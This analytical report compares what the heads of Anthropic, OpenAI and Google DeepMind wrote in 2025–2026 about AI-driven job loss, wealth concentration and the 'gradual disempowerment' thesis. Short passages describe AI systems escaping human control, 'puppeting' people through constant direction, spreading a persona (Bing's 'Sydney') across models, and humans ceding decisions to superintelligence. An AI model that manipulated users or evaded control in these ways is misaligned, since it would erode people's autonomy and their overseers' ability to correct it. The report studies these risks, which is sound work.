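# What the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote about job loss, economic power and human control, 2025–2026

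## The leaders' texts and the idea of structural disempowerment

In 2025 and 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published essays and gave interviews on how artificial intelligence may affect work, wealth and people's say over their own future. All three men head frontier AI companies, which train the most capable general AI models. They decide much of what gets built and see new systems before the public does.

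They also gain if the technology succeeds. Anthropic, which Amodei co-founded, went public on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026). Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, attributed OpenAI's huge purchases of computing power, despite its relatively small revenue, to a belief in universal prosperity, so his forecast of plenty also serves to justify his company's spending. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* argues that if the aim is to put AI in everyone's hands, OpenAI can remain a central provider and still present itself as a force for decentralisation. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis puts faster drug discovery first among the problems AI will help to solve, and he also heads Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery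 company. These interests don't make the leaders' forecasts false, but they do mean that warnings about the product deserve more weight than praise of it. Warnings that AI will soon replace most workers are a partial exception, because they also imply that AI is worth buying.

The three men use different terms for what they are building. Amodei writes of "powerful AI", a model that beats Nobel Prize winners in most fields, works alone for days or weeks and runs in millions of copies. Hassabis prefers "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a system with all the cognitive abilities of the brain. Altman and OpenAI often speak of "superintelligence", AI that outperforms the most capable people at nearly all mental work. These differences matter little for jobs and influence, since any of these systems could do the thinking part of almost any job.

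### How far each text commits its author

A signed essay gives its author time to choose words carefully and add conditions. Amodei did so in *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), warning at the start that nothing in the essay expresses certainty, or even likelihood. He also treats his essays as the record of what he thinks. In November 2026, *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that executives elsewhere objected to a view common inside Anthropic, that people should hand some decisions to superintelligent systems. Amodei replied on X the same day, and *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes him pointing to "hundreds of pages of essays" on democratic control of AI. It is therefore fair to hold him to those essays. The post is weaker evidence because he wrote it within hours to rebut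 a charge, though the passages quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) show that he plainly denied it.

Leaders commit themselves less in interviews than in signed writing, because they answer someone else's questions within seconds. Readers also often get the remarks second-hand. Amodei gave his May 2025 warning about entry-level office jobs in an interview with Axios. Altman told the podcaster David Senra in August 2026 that people should "deeply control the future", and many readers saw the remark through SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered in too few hands* (2026). It is useful to check whether a speaker has repeated a remark in signed writing, as Hassabis did with his claim about the scale of the change. Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes him in conversation saying that AGI could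 have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster, and he repeated the comparison in his July essay.

Company papers may not be the leader's own words. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) and *Building standards for the next phase of AI* have no named author. They show what the company was willing to publish, but Altman may not have written any of it.

Several important texts fall between essay and company paper. Altman alone signed *Our principles*, but it is on OpenAI's website and mostly uses "we". He wrote *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) with Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the company itself signed *People must remain in control of the future*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, summarised it as a call for AI companies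 to agree on limits to how smart superintelligence gets. Twelve days earlier, Altman had told the New York Times that he and Brockman both thought handing control to AI was a "terrible idea" but differed on the risks and safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). The joint text is therefore probably what both men could accept, and may not include everything either believes.

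At Google, it is easier to separate the leader's views from the company's. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) describes the July essay as a personal manifesto. It was later republished by the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI that opened on 16 September 2026 (Curi, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, 2026). Under the institute's disclaimer, no piece should be taken as Google's official view. This also applies to "Economic policy for AGI", in which Julian Jacobs and Alex Imas assess eleven policies. Their essay is evidence of what people around Hassabis are thinking about, but it does not commit him or Google.

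In *Our principles*, Altman reserved the right to revise the principles and promised to be open about any change. As an example, he wrote that OpenAI might one day have to trade some of people's empowerment for more resilience.

The table lists the main texts, beginning with "Three Observations", which Altman published on his personal blog. He published "The Gentle Singularity" there four months later.

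| Date | Author or speaker | Text | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Altman | "Three Observations" | Personal essay | The falling cost of AI and how to spread its gains |
| May 2025 | Amodei | Interview with Axios | Interview | The loss of entry-level office jobs |
| June 2025 | Altman | "The Gentle Singularity" | Personal essay | A gradual passage to superintelligence |
| 6 November 2025 | OpenAI | *AI progress and recommendations* | Company paper | The pace of progress and how to steer it toward broad benefit |
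| January 2026 | Amodei | *The Adolescence of Technology* | Personal essay | Five kinds of risk from powerful AI, economic disruption among them |
| 26 April 2026 | Altman | *Our principles* | Signed text on the company site | Whether a few companies or the public will hold power |
| 8 June 2026 | Altman and Pachocki | *Built for broad benefit* | Signed text on the company site | Wide access to AI, and a case against automating everything |
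| June 2026 | Hassabis | Conversation at Stanford Graduate School of Business | Interview | The scale of AGI and the race between laboratories |
| 14 July 2026 | Hassabis | *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* | Personal essay | A standards body for frontier models, with closing questions on economics and purpose |
| 23 August 2026 | Altman | Podcast with David Senra, via SiliconANGLE | Interview | The danger of too few people controlling AI |
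| September 2026 | Hassabis, with Shane Legg and James Manyika | "Introducing the DeepMind Institute", on the DeepMind Institute site | Joint essay | The need for many disciplines to study AGI |
| 21 September 2026 | OpenAI | *Building standards for the next phase of AI* | Company paper | Shared global standards for testing and reporting |
| 18 November 2026 | Altman | New York Times interview, via EconoTimes | Interview | Why people should keep control |
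| 25 November 2026 | Amodei | Post on X, via Castro | Social media post | A denial that people should surrender free will to AI |
| 30 November 2026 | Altman and Brockman, with OpenAI | *People must remain in control of the future* | Signed company text | Limits on how far superintelligence may outstrip people |

### How people could lose influence without a takeover

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) examined a slower route to catastrophe, in which AI improves incrementally, without a sudden jump in ability or a revolt, while firms, governments and individuals keep following their incentives. Most writing on AI catastrophe instead imagines a person misusing AI or a system turning on its makers.

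Kulveit and colleagues start with why institutions serve people. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike, boycott and choose what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because institutions depend on them. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a song or a creed needs an audience to pass it on. An institution that needs people has to keep them reasonably healthy, educated and willing. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more than voting, and that people overlook it because nobody has ever lived in a society without it.

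Economic leverage is the bargaining power people have because employers and governments need their work, taxes and cooperation. Structural disempowerment is the loss of human influence that follows when institutions stop depending on people, whether or not anyone intends it. "Gradual disempowerment" is the thesis that this loss could happen step by step until people cannot reverse it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, and about 60% of GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century. People earn money by making things for others and spend it on what they want, so their wants influence what gets produced. If AI does the work, households lose their wages and, without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, that influence as well. Earlier machines did not have this effect because each took over a narrow task. A calculator could do arithmetic, but a person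 still had to know when arithmetic was useful. AI can increasingly do both, which leaves displaced workers with no higher-level task to move to.

Firms have several reasons to switch from people to AI. A human expert takes years to train, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing. Employers owe payroll taxes and minimum wages for people but almost nothing comparable for software. Once workers and firms expect a skill to lose its value, they stop investing in it, which makes people even less competitive. These effects may not lower wages early on. In a simplified model that draws on simulations by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, wages rise at first and collapse before automation is complete. Good wage figures in the early years would therefore count neither for nor against the thesis, which makes it harder to test.

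Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may grow richer, through shares or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, with no work requirement), while their part in economic decisions shrinks toward nothing. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people can't afford even necessities. A forecast of general prosperity rules out only absolute disempowerment.

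The state depends on people to pay taxes, serve as soldiers and police, and run the legal system. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly argued that rulers' need for taxes and soldiers pushed them to build more inclusive institutions. Automation reverses that process. A government funded by AI profits has less reason to keep its citizens productive or represented. Officers know that soldiers and police can refuse orders; an automated force removes that check, and with good enough surveillance a government can stop a protest before it forms. If AI also drafts and interprets the laws, citizens may not understand the rules they live under. The nearest thing to evidence for this is the rentier state, whose government lives on oil or similar income and so answers less to its citizens. The case is suggestive, but the paper offers it as an illustration and does not estimate how much the need for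 taxes protects citizens.

Culture also depends on people, because beliefs and habits spread from person to person. One that ruins its community tends to disappear with it, which has roughly limited how harmful a lasting ideology could be. Once AI systems write, recommend and consume much of what circulates, an idea can spread without benefiting the people who hold it. In one early case, which did little harm, a cultural pattern spread partly through machines. Microsoft's Bing chatbot fell into a volatile persona called Sydney in 2023. Users shared the exchanges, the text entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies can now slip into the same persona after a few lines of prompting.

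Kulveit and colleagues argue that these spheres don't necessarily check one another, because whichever has more power can influence the others. A government could tax and regulate the AI economy, but companies can also influence government, as tobacco companies did when they spent decades using their money to shape both law and public attitudes. State support for people whom the market no longer needs can also leave them vulnerable, because their welfare then depends on the state's goodwill just when the state needs them less.

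Structural disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it. A firm that insists on human approval for each decision loses business to one that doesn't, a government that keeps people in its planning staff fears a rival that has automated, and a lonely person chooses an AI companion because it is patient. Kulveit and colleagues consider it insufficient to make individual AI systems obedient, because this could happen even if every system did exactly what its owner asked. The thesis also differs from a concentration of economic power, where so much wealth sits in so few hands that its owners can steer government policy. Some people remain in charge in that case, whereas under structural disempowerment even the owners may hand over decisions to AI in order to keep up.

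Reversing disempowerment would be hard because the remedies require giving up money and power. The more value firms lose by following a rule on human oversight, the more they gain by evading it. A country that restrains itself alone may fall behind, until the strongest economies are in states whose citizens have the least power. Kulveit and colleagues think intervention is still possible but say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. They propose measures of the problem, such as the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, but report no values for them. Their case rests on history and economic reasoning. *Why do we need social singularity? (2026)* questions the mechanisms in such scenarios, which assume uninterrupted technical progress.

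### Seven claims

The thesis breaks down into seven claims, and a reader can accept some of them without the rest.

1. Many people lose their work, because AI does it better or more cheaply.
2. The loss lasts. AI can also do the new tasks that growth creates, so comparable work does not appear.
3. Economic weight carries political weight. Governments listen to people partly because they need their labour, taxes and cooperation, and they listen less when the need goes.
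4. Competition is enough to bring this about. No AI has to plot, and no person has to want the result.
5. States and culture are affected too, through their own use of AI as well as through the economy.
6. The losses reinforce each other, since weakness in one sphere removes a defence in the next.
7. The result is hard to reverse, because people would need the influence they have lost in order to win it back.

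Only the first two claims concern jobs. Someone who accepts both can still believe that citizens without work would keep their influence by voting, and so see a problem of income where Kulveit and colleagues see a loss of control. The claim about competition bears most directly on the leaders because, if it is right, their good intentions are not enough when their companies have to keep up with rivals. The claim that the result is hard to reverse has the least evidence, because no society has yet run without its people's labour.

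## Amodei: AI replaces labour in general, and citizens lose their leverage

### The forecast of May 2025

Amodei's best-known forecast about job loss comes from an interview in May 2025. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) paraphrases him as saying that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10% and 20% in the next one to five years. He is less precise in the direct quotations, where he imagines a cure for cancer, 10% annual growth, a balanced budget and 20% of people without jobs. The reporters describe this as one very possible scenario.

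The losses in this scenario come from ordinary hiring decisions. Employers notice that AI costs less than staff, stop opening new positions, leave vacancies empty and then replace the people they have, all within a short time. Entry-level office work goes first because AI could already do much of it. The day after the Axios article, Amodei told CNN he thought AI could summarise a document, turn a set of sources into a report and write code about as well as a smart college student, according to Maruf, in *Takeaways from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s CNN interview*. He said about 60% of people were using AI to help with their work and 40% to do the work for them, and that the gap was closing. He also said that eventually no job would be safe, including his own.

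The forecast changed as other people repeated it. CNN (2025) titled a clip of its interview with a warning about "all" white-collar entry-level jobs, although Axios had reported half. When Amodei stood by the forecast that November, Reason (2025) kept the range of one to five years, but CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* gave only "within the next five years". *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), also left out the one-year minimum. Puri (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years*, still gave the forecast as the next five years, although eighteen months had passed since he first made it.

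The forecast can be tested only if its period is counted from a fixed date, not restarted at each retelling. Counted from May 2025, the period ends between May 2026 and May 2030. The earlier date has passed without mass unemployment. The US unemployment rate was 4.2% in June 2026, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath — yet*, and Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, saw no significant effect of AI on the labour market so far. The later date is more than three years away, so the forecast could still prove right or wrong.

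In January 2026 Amodei complained about a different misreading. He wrote that some people had missed the time range and thought he was describing job losses already under way, which he agreed was probably not the case. He restated the forecast in his own words as half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, so the Axios paraphrase was fair on those two points. He gave no unemployment rate this time. In one place he wrote that AI "could displace" half of these jobs, and in another that half of them will be "disrupted". Anyone checking the forecast in 2030 will need to know which he meant, because a disrupted job may survive in a different form, whereas someone whose job AI displaces has lost it.

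The range is wide mainly because Amodei is unsure how fast companies will adopt AI. He has fewer doubts about how fast AI will improve. In a footnote he writes that AI more capable than everyone might be only one or two years away, but that many of its effects on society could take a few years longer.

### How workers recovered from earlier machines

Amodei explained the reasoning behind the forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Some critics had accused him of the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every task a machine takes leaves less for people. He agrees that this belief is mistaken and uses farming to explain why.

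Early farm machines, such as better ploughs, let a farmer get more done in a day, and wages rose with output. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over whole tasks. Farmers did less and less of the total work, but what they did was worth more, because the machines were of little use without it. When machines do 90% of a job, a worker can spend the whole day on the other 10% and turn out ten times as much. In general, if machines do a share *a* of the work, output per worker rises by a factor of 1/(1 − *a*), which is a hundred at 99%.

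This keeps people employed only if customers want much more of the product. Amodei relies on the Jevons paradox, named after the 19th-century British economist William Stanley Jevons, who observed that coal consumption rose as steam engines became more efficient, because people found more uses for the cheaper power. Amodei writes that farmers' wages, and perhaps even their numbers, similarly kept rising while machines took over more of the job.

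Then tractors and combine harvesters took over nearly all farm work, and farm employment collapsed. About 250 years ago, 90% of Americans lived on farms, and 50–60% of European workers were in agriculture. Both figures are now in the low single digits. People who left farming went into factories, and later generations went into offices. Each shift was painful for a while, but wages kept up with economic growth and full employment returned.

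The recovery depended on people having other work that machines could not do. Amodei thinks AI might also leave people such work, but he would "bet pretty strongly against it".

### Why he expects AI to be different

Amodei gives four reasons, beginning with speed. In two years AI went from barely completing a single line of code to writing all or nearly all of the code for some engineers, including some at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's newest model at the time, did better on one of its engineering interviews than any human candidate had. Amodei adds that writing code is only part of an engineer's job, which also includes testing, managing computer systems and improving the product. He thinks fast change makes the transition unusually painful because workers and employers adjust slowly, but that speed alone doesn't prevent a recovery afterwards.

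Amodei argues that AI's cognitive breadth matters more in the long run. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require different knowledge but similar general abilities. If AI could do only the legal work, young lawyers could move into consulting and students could change their degree, but it is advancing in all three fields at once. He says it will also be good at the new jobs that growth would normally create. The comparison with farming therefore fails, because farm workers moved to factories, where a threshing machine could not do the work. He concludes that AI is a "general labor substitute for humans", whereas earlier machines substituted for particular jobs.

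He also expects AI to displace people according to their ability. Anthropic's models progressed from mediocre to strong to very strong at coding, and he saw the same progression beginning in other office work. People can retrain when a particular skill loses its value, but it isn't clear what they can do when a cheap machine surpasses their general intellectual ability. Amodei fears that such people could form an "underclass", out of work or on very low wages. Some economists believe that computers already widened the wage gap by favouring skilled workers, though he notes that others dispute this. He expects AI to have a stronger effect of the same kind.

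The worry that AI will displace less intellectually able people first, then more able ones, differs from the one in the May 2025 forecast, which was about entry-level workers. A first-year lawyer is inexperienced but not necessarily less able, and most inexperienced people become experienced if someone hires them. The early evidence fits inexperience better. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16% relative to other workers, while that of experienced workers held steady. They sorted people by age and occupation rather than ability, so their result can't confirm that AI is displacing less able people first.

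The last reason is that AI companies quickly fix whatever their models do badly. A machine that makes widgets may still need someone to load the raw material. If loading takes 1% of the effort that making widgets by hand used to take, the same workers can produce a hundred times as many, and their jobs are safe as long as the machine can't do the loading itself. But AI companies test every new model, hear from customers where it fails, and train the next model on examples of the tasks it failed. Early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many users thought this was a permanent limit. Amodei says nearly every weakness like this has disappeared quickly, often within a few months.

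As AI closes its gaps, *a* approaches one in each job. When AI does 99% of a job, the worker who does the rest is a hundred times as productive. At 100%, the job needs no worker, and people have to find a different occupation, which the breadth of AI makes difficult. The closing of gaps and the breadth of AI together make the case for lasting job loss. The speed of AI progress makes the transition worse, and the way AI displaces people by ability affects who suffers first.

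McCrory disagrees about the gaps. Lichtenberg reports that in July 2026 he called AI's abilities "stubbornly jagged" and said there was no job in the US Labor Department's classification for which Claude handled every task. Six months earlier, Amodei had written that models were advancing fairly evenly in every direction, so their uneven abilities might not matter in the end. Both statements can be true if the gaps are closing slowly. But a gap that lasts ten years protects a worker for a good part of a career, and an image generator's trouble with fingers is weak evidence about how long it takes to automate the last tenth of a nurse's or a lawyer's job.

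### His answers to the sceptics

Many economists expect AI to spread slowly through the economy, whatever it can do in principle. Amodei accepts that some companies will take years to adopt it, and says he allowed for this in his forecast. Without that allowance he would have given a shorter range, because he suspected that AI able to do most or all jobs would arrive in much less than five years. He doubts that slow adoption will protect workers for long, because he expects start-ups to help these companies adopt AI or, if that fails, to take their customers with far fewer employees. He adds that wealth could then concentrate in Silicon Valley, which would become a separate economy running at a different speed from the rest.

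Amodei expects physical work to last a little longer. Machines already do much of the work in manufacturing and will soon do much of the driving, and powerful AI could both speed up the design of robots and control them. He is less certain about jobs where people want a human being. His sister, who had medical problems during a pregnancy, found Claude better than her doctors at both bedside manner and diagnosis, but one family's experience is weak evidence about the demand for nurses or teachers. His stronger argument is that jobs needing a human touch would have to absorb nearly everyone in the labour market. He also rejects the claim that comparative advantage, the gain from each party specialising in what it does relatively well, would keep people in work at decent wages.

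Amodei is more certain that AI will disrupt the labour market than that the disruption will be permanent. He allows that the market might be resilient enough to adapt, and insists only that the short-term disruption will be larger than any before it. Yet a few paragraphs later, after listing remedies that he regards as ways to buy time, he writes, "In the end AI will be able to do everything". If that is right, the labour market will have nothing left to adapt to, which makes his earlier allowance hard to take seriously. The most charitable reading is that he believes displacement will be permanent but knows he has better evidence for the short-term disruption.

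### From lost wages to lost influence

Amodei treats the concentration of economic power as a separate problem from job loss. He writes that people could lose power to AI systems that escape control, to governments that use AI to coerce them, or to a small group so rich that it effectively controls policy. In the last case, ordinary citizens would have no influence because they lacked economic leverage. He argues that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the idea that the economy cannot operate without the population as a whole. If citizens lose that leverage, the implicit social contract of democracy may stop working. He worries that this is already beginning.

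He had made the same argument to Axios in May 2025, saying that the balance of power in a democracy is "premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value". Almost nobody repeated that sentence, although it makes a broader claim than the job figures do. A country can deal with 20% unemployment by paying people benefits, but if he is right, benefits would not restore their leverage.

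Amodei spends only a few sentences of the essay on how losing wages would lead to losing power, saying that others have written about it and he needn't go into detail. He doesn't explain how citizens' economic importance gives them political influence, or how long voting rights would last once the economy no longer needed the voters. Kulveit and colleagues explain much of this in their account of taxes, strikes and soldiers. Amodei applies the same logic to soldiers elsewhere in the essay, where he fears that a handful of people could operate a drone army without anyone else's cooperation, but there he is discussing people who seize power on purpose.

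His sentence about wealth and leverage also joins two dangers that can occur separately. If everyone in a country owned an equal share of the machines, nobody would be rich enough to buy the government, but nobody would need anyone else's work. During the Gilded Age, in the late 19th-century United States, a few men made enormous industrial fortunes, but their railways and refineries could not run without workers, who went on strike.

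The figures in the essay cover only wealth. John D. Rockefeller, the richest industrialist of the Gilded Age, had a fortune equal to about 2% of US GDP. Amodei puts the same share today at $600 billion, and Elon Musk had already passed it with roughly $700 billion, or about 2.3% of a $30 trillion GDP. Amodei admits in a footnote that the ratio compares unlike things, because a fortune is a stock of wealth and GDP is a year's flow of production. He uses it because total national wealth is harder to measure and personal incomes vary too much from year to year. The ratio is good enough for comparing two fortunes more than a century apart.

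If powerful AI arrives, Amodei thinks AI companies, chip makers and perhaps firms that build on their products could take in about $3 trillion a year and be worth about $30 trillion, with personal fortunes "well into the trillions". In another footnote, he bases the revenue figure on an estimate that all labour across the economy is worth $60 trillion a year. If a company supplied a quarter of that labour, worth $15 trillion at human prices, and charged a fifth as much, its revenue would be $3 trillion, or 5% of the total. For this calculation he assumes that demand for labour stays the same, but he adds that lower prices would almost certainly increase it.

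Amodei does not explain why the valuation is ten times the revenue. The valuation is about the size of the US economy today. A founder who owned a tenth of such a company would have $3 trillion, equal to 10% of present GDP and five times Rockefeller's share. If the economy grew at the 10–20% a year that Amodei thinks possible, it would double in four to seven years, so the fortune would be a smaller share of GDP by the time it existed, though still far larger than Rockefeller's.

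The same footnote connects his fears about wealth to his fears about work. When the company in the example takes $3 trillion, its customers save $12 trillion, which they can keep as profit or pass on in lower prices. The people who used to earn the $15 trillion have to find something else to do. If demand grew enough to employ them elsewhere, the founder would be just as rich, but the public would keep the leverage that Amodei says democracy depends on. His argument for the political danger therefore depends on his claim that displaced workers will have nowhere to go, not on the wealth figures alone.

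Amodei sees an early sign of the danger in the relationship between government and the AI industry. Data centres already account for a substantial fraction of US economic growth. He attributes this to investors anticipating gains from AI, whose contribution to productivity is still small. The more a government relies on this spending, the more reason it has to please the few companies behind it, which gives them the kind of leverage he expects workers to lose. He sees the results in tech companies' reluctance to criticise the government and in the government's strong opposition to regulating AI.

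Anthropic is one of those companies, and Amodei told CBS News in November 2025 that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making the decisions about AI. In a podcast in February 2026, he said that power had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident", and that there was some randomness in who ended up leading the companies (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*).

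### People whom AI directs, and people whom the economy does not need

Near the end of *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei describes how people could lose control of their lives even if nobody uses force and nobody is poor. He asks whether people could be "puppeted" by AI systems that watch everything they do and constantly tell them what to do and say. Such a life might go well by most measures, but it would have no freedom and nothing to be proud of. He also wonders whether AI could invent a religion and convert millions of people, or whether most people could become addicted to talking to it. He writes that all of this could happen through normal business incentives and "nominally consensual transactions".

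This is close to what Kulveit and colleagues describe, since it could happen without anyone wanting it, through services that people chose. Amodei's main safeguard is to give AI models a real concern for their users' long-term interests, partly by improving Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the character and values the model should have. That might protect a user from a manipulative assistant, but it is less clear that it would help when the advice is good. A person who follows excellent advice all day still makes few decisions, and a company whose assistant held back advice for the user's sake could lose customers to one whose assistant didn't.

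Amodei is more hopeful about purpose, which he calls "a matter of attitude". He writes that people don't need to be the best in the world at something to find it worth doing, and that they can live for stories and projects they love, provided that society stops tying self-worth to economic value. He warns that society may handle this change badly. Even if it went well, it would solve only the psychological half of the problem. By his own account, economic value also gives people political leverage, so people who were happy without jobs would still have nothing to withhold from a government that ignored them.

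Amodei had worked out most of this view by October 2024, when he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay on the good that AI might do. He argued that meaning comes mostly from human relationships and only to a small degree from economic labour. As an example, he said he might spend a day trying to get faster at cycling up a mountain, and it made no difference to him that someone else was much better at it. He found it harder to answer the economic question of what happens if most or all people have nothing useful to contribute to an advanced AI economy.

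In 2024 he was optimistic about the short term. As long as AI did only 90% of a job better than people, the other 10% would expand to employ almost everyone. Even after AI was better at everything, comparative advantage could keep people useful if AI remained expensive for some tasks, and people would keep an edge in the physical world for a good while. But in the long run he expected AI to become so capable and so cheap that none of this would hold, and then "our current economic setup will no longer make sense". He therefore already believed in permanent displacement before he issued the warnings of 2025, and the May 2025 forecast added a date and a number.

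Amodei could only guess what would replace the present economy. A large universal basic income might be part of the answer, though he suspected only a small part. Another possibility was a capitalist economy of AI systems, which would give people resources based on what the systems judged it made sense to reward in them. Those judgements would ultimately derive from human values. People would receive a great deal because the economy would be gigantic.

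They would also live on terms set by someone else. A worker can leave an employer who pays too little, but someone whom an AI system pays for being kind or curious, or for whatever else it has learned to reward, would have to satisfy the system or persuade somebody to change it. Amodei did not say who could change it. He offered the idea as one of several speculations, said that all of them had "tons of possible problems" and warned that some directions could be exploitative or dystopian. In his November 2026 post, as Castro reported, he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and this would presumably apply to a system that set everyone's income.

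### What changed in 2026

In May 2026 Amodei seemed to soften. Speaking beside Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, he said that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%, which expands to fill their time and makes them ten times as productive. He cited the Jevons paradox and Amdahl's law, a computer science principle that the slowest part of a system limits the speed of the whole. If people are the slowest part, their work becomes the most valuable. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, saw this as a change of narrative and suggested that either Amodei had updated his view on new evidence, or the bloodbath talk had become politically damaging while Anthropic was fighting a lawsuit with the Pentagon.

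A simpler explanation is that he had made the argument before, and that his theory had changed very little even though his emphasis had changed a good deal. *Machines of Loving Grace* presents the 90% case as a description of the short term, and *The Adolescence of Technology* presents it as the stage before a job disappears. Speaking publicly with a banker, he dwelt on the comfortable stage and left out the job loss that follows. He did mention in the same conversation that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies, and that a system under unusual strain might show "weird behaviors" and "big disruption".

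A month later, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on what governments should do. He calls enduring job displacement "undesirable and dangerous" and says everyone should try to minimise or prevent it. He also mentions new opportunities, such as businesses with a handful of staff and hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. But he sees a "decent possibility" that AI will cause significant and enduring job loss despite all efforts. He says this may be "an intrinsic property of the technology", because AI replicates human cognition so broadly.

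January's "bet pretty strongly" and June's "decent possibility" refer to different outcomes, so the weaker wording in June doesn't necessarily mean Amodei had become less confident. In January he was betting against a repeat of the normal recovery, and he might have won even if a very painful transition had ended in full employment. In June he gave a vague probability for the permanent loss of work. The word "intrinsic" matters more than the odds, because if the loss comes from what AI is, employers who expand instead of cutting staff, and governments that pay them to do so, can delay it but not prevent it.

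He also argued that governments have usually had to trade growth against equality, because growth was fragile and high taxes could damage it. Powerful AI, he wrote, could make growth fast and robust while removing the demand for many people's work. The economy might then get stuck in "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality", and the difficulty would be sharing the gains, since they would be easy to produce.

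In the June essay, Amodei writes that any response to job loss has to address meaning, purpose and agency as well as income, and that meaning and agency are "ultimately more important". He says that policy cannot directly address them and that society as a whole has to work them out. In his view, governments can help mainly by slowing job loss and supporting people in the meantime. He is optimistic about the result, and points out that people still devote their lives to chess, Go and mountain climbing although machines can do all three better.

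Chess is a good example of purpose, but a poor one of agency if agency includes a say in how one's country is run. Playing chess takes only an opponent and some free time, whereas having that say depends on institutions that respond to citizens, and laws can do a great deal about those. Amodei clearly knows this, because the same essay has a chapter on limiting the power of the state. He argues there that it isn't safe to entrust AI fully to either governments or companies and that both need checks on their power, but he doesn't connect this to the chapter on jobs.

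In January Amodei wrote that democracy rests on the economy's need for the population, so the public could lose its influence merely because its work was no longer needed. His June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, does not include this argument. It treats job loss as a problem of income and meaning, and the loss of political power as a problem of governments or companies taking too much of it, as the East India Company did when it took on the functions of a state.

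## Altman: people find new work, and wide access to AI spreads power

Altman agrees with Amodei that AI will eliminate whole classes of jobs, but he expects people to invent new ones. He also thinks power will spread if strong AI becomes cheap enough for everyone to use. He made this case in two short essays in 2025. His later interviews and OpenAI's 2026 policy papers add important qualifications.

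### Cheap intelligence for everyone

In *Three Observations*, from February 2025, Altman writes that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each equal gain in intelligence takes several times the resources of the one before. He adds that the value of these gains to society grows faster than exponentially. If both statements are true, value grows faster than spending, and he sees no reason for the exponential growth of investment to stop soon. He gives no evidence for the claim about value, although his conclusion depends on it.

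He bases his hopes for ordinary people on another observation, that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. By 2035, he writes, anyone should be able to command as much intellectual capacity as everyone had in 2025. That roughly fits the price trend. If the price falls tenfold every year for ten years, a dollar will buy ten billion times as much AI, and about eight billion people were alive in 2025. Computer chips improved much more slowly under Moore's law, which Altman gives as a doubling every 18 months, or about a hundredfold in ten years.

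Altman expects this to make individuals more powerful. Many talented people lack the money or staff to carry out their ideas, and cheap AI would give them the expertise and labour they need. He thinks determination and good judgement about what to do would then be worth more than they are now.

Altman writes that technological progress tends to make people healthier and richer on average but doesn't automatically make them more equal. He worries that the balance of power between capital and labour "could easily get messed up", and thinks this may require early intervention. He is open to giving everyone on Earth a "compute budget" that would let them use a lot of AI, but he also sees many ways in which simply driving down the price of intelligence would have the same effect.

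If the price of AI fell tenfold, a student's $20 would buy ten times as much, but so would a corporation's $20 million, and the corporation would still have a million times as much AI as the student. A compute budget, unlike a lower price, would change their shares. If people could trade it, it would also give each of them something that others want, as their labour does now, whereas someone who buys AI at the same price as everybody else has nothing special to offer. Low prices are therefore a better answer to poverty than to the imbalance Altman was worried about. He expects land and luxury goods to become more expensive even as most other things get cheaper, so relative wealth would still matter.

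Altman argues that society has to choose a direction. OpenAI wants to move toward individual empowerment as AGI approaches, perhaps by releasing more of its models openly, and accepts that this involves trade-offs with safety. The other likely path, in Altman's view, is that authoritarian governments use AI to watch and control their populations. The case for giving AI to as many people as possible would be strong if these were the only two possibilities, but the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen without a dictator. Firms and governments could gradually stop needing people even if everyone had an excellent AI assistant.

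### Why he expects people to find new work

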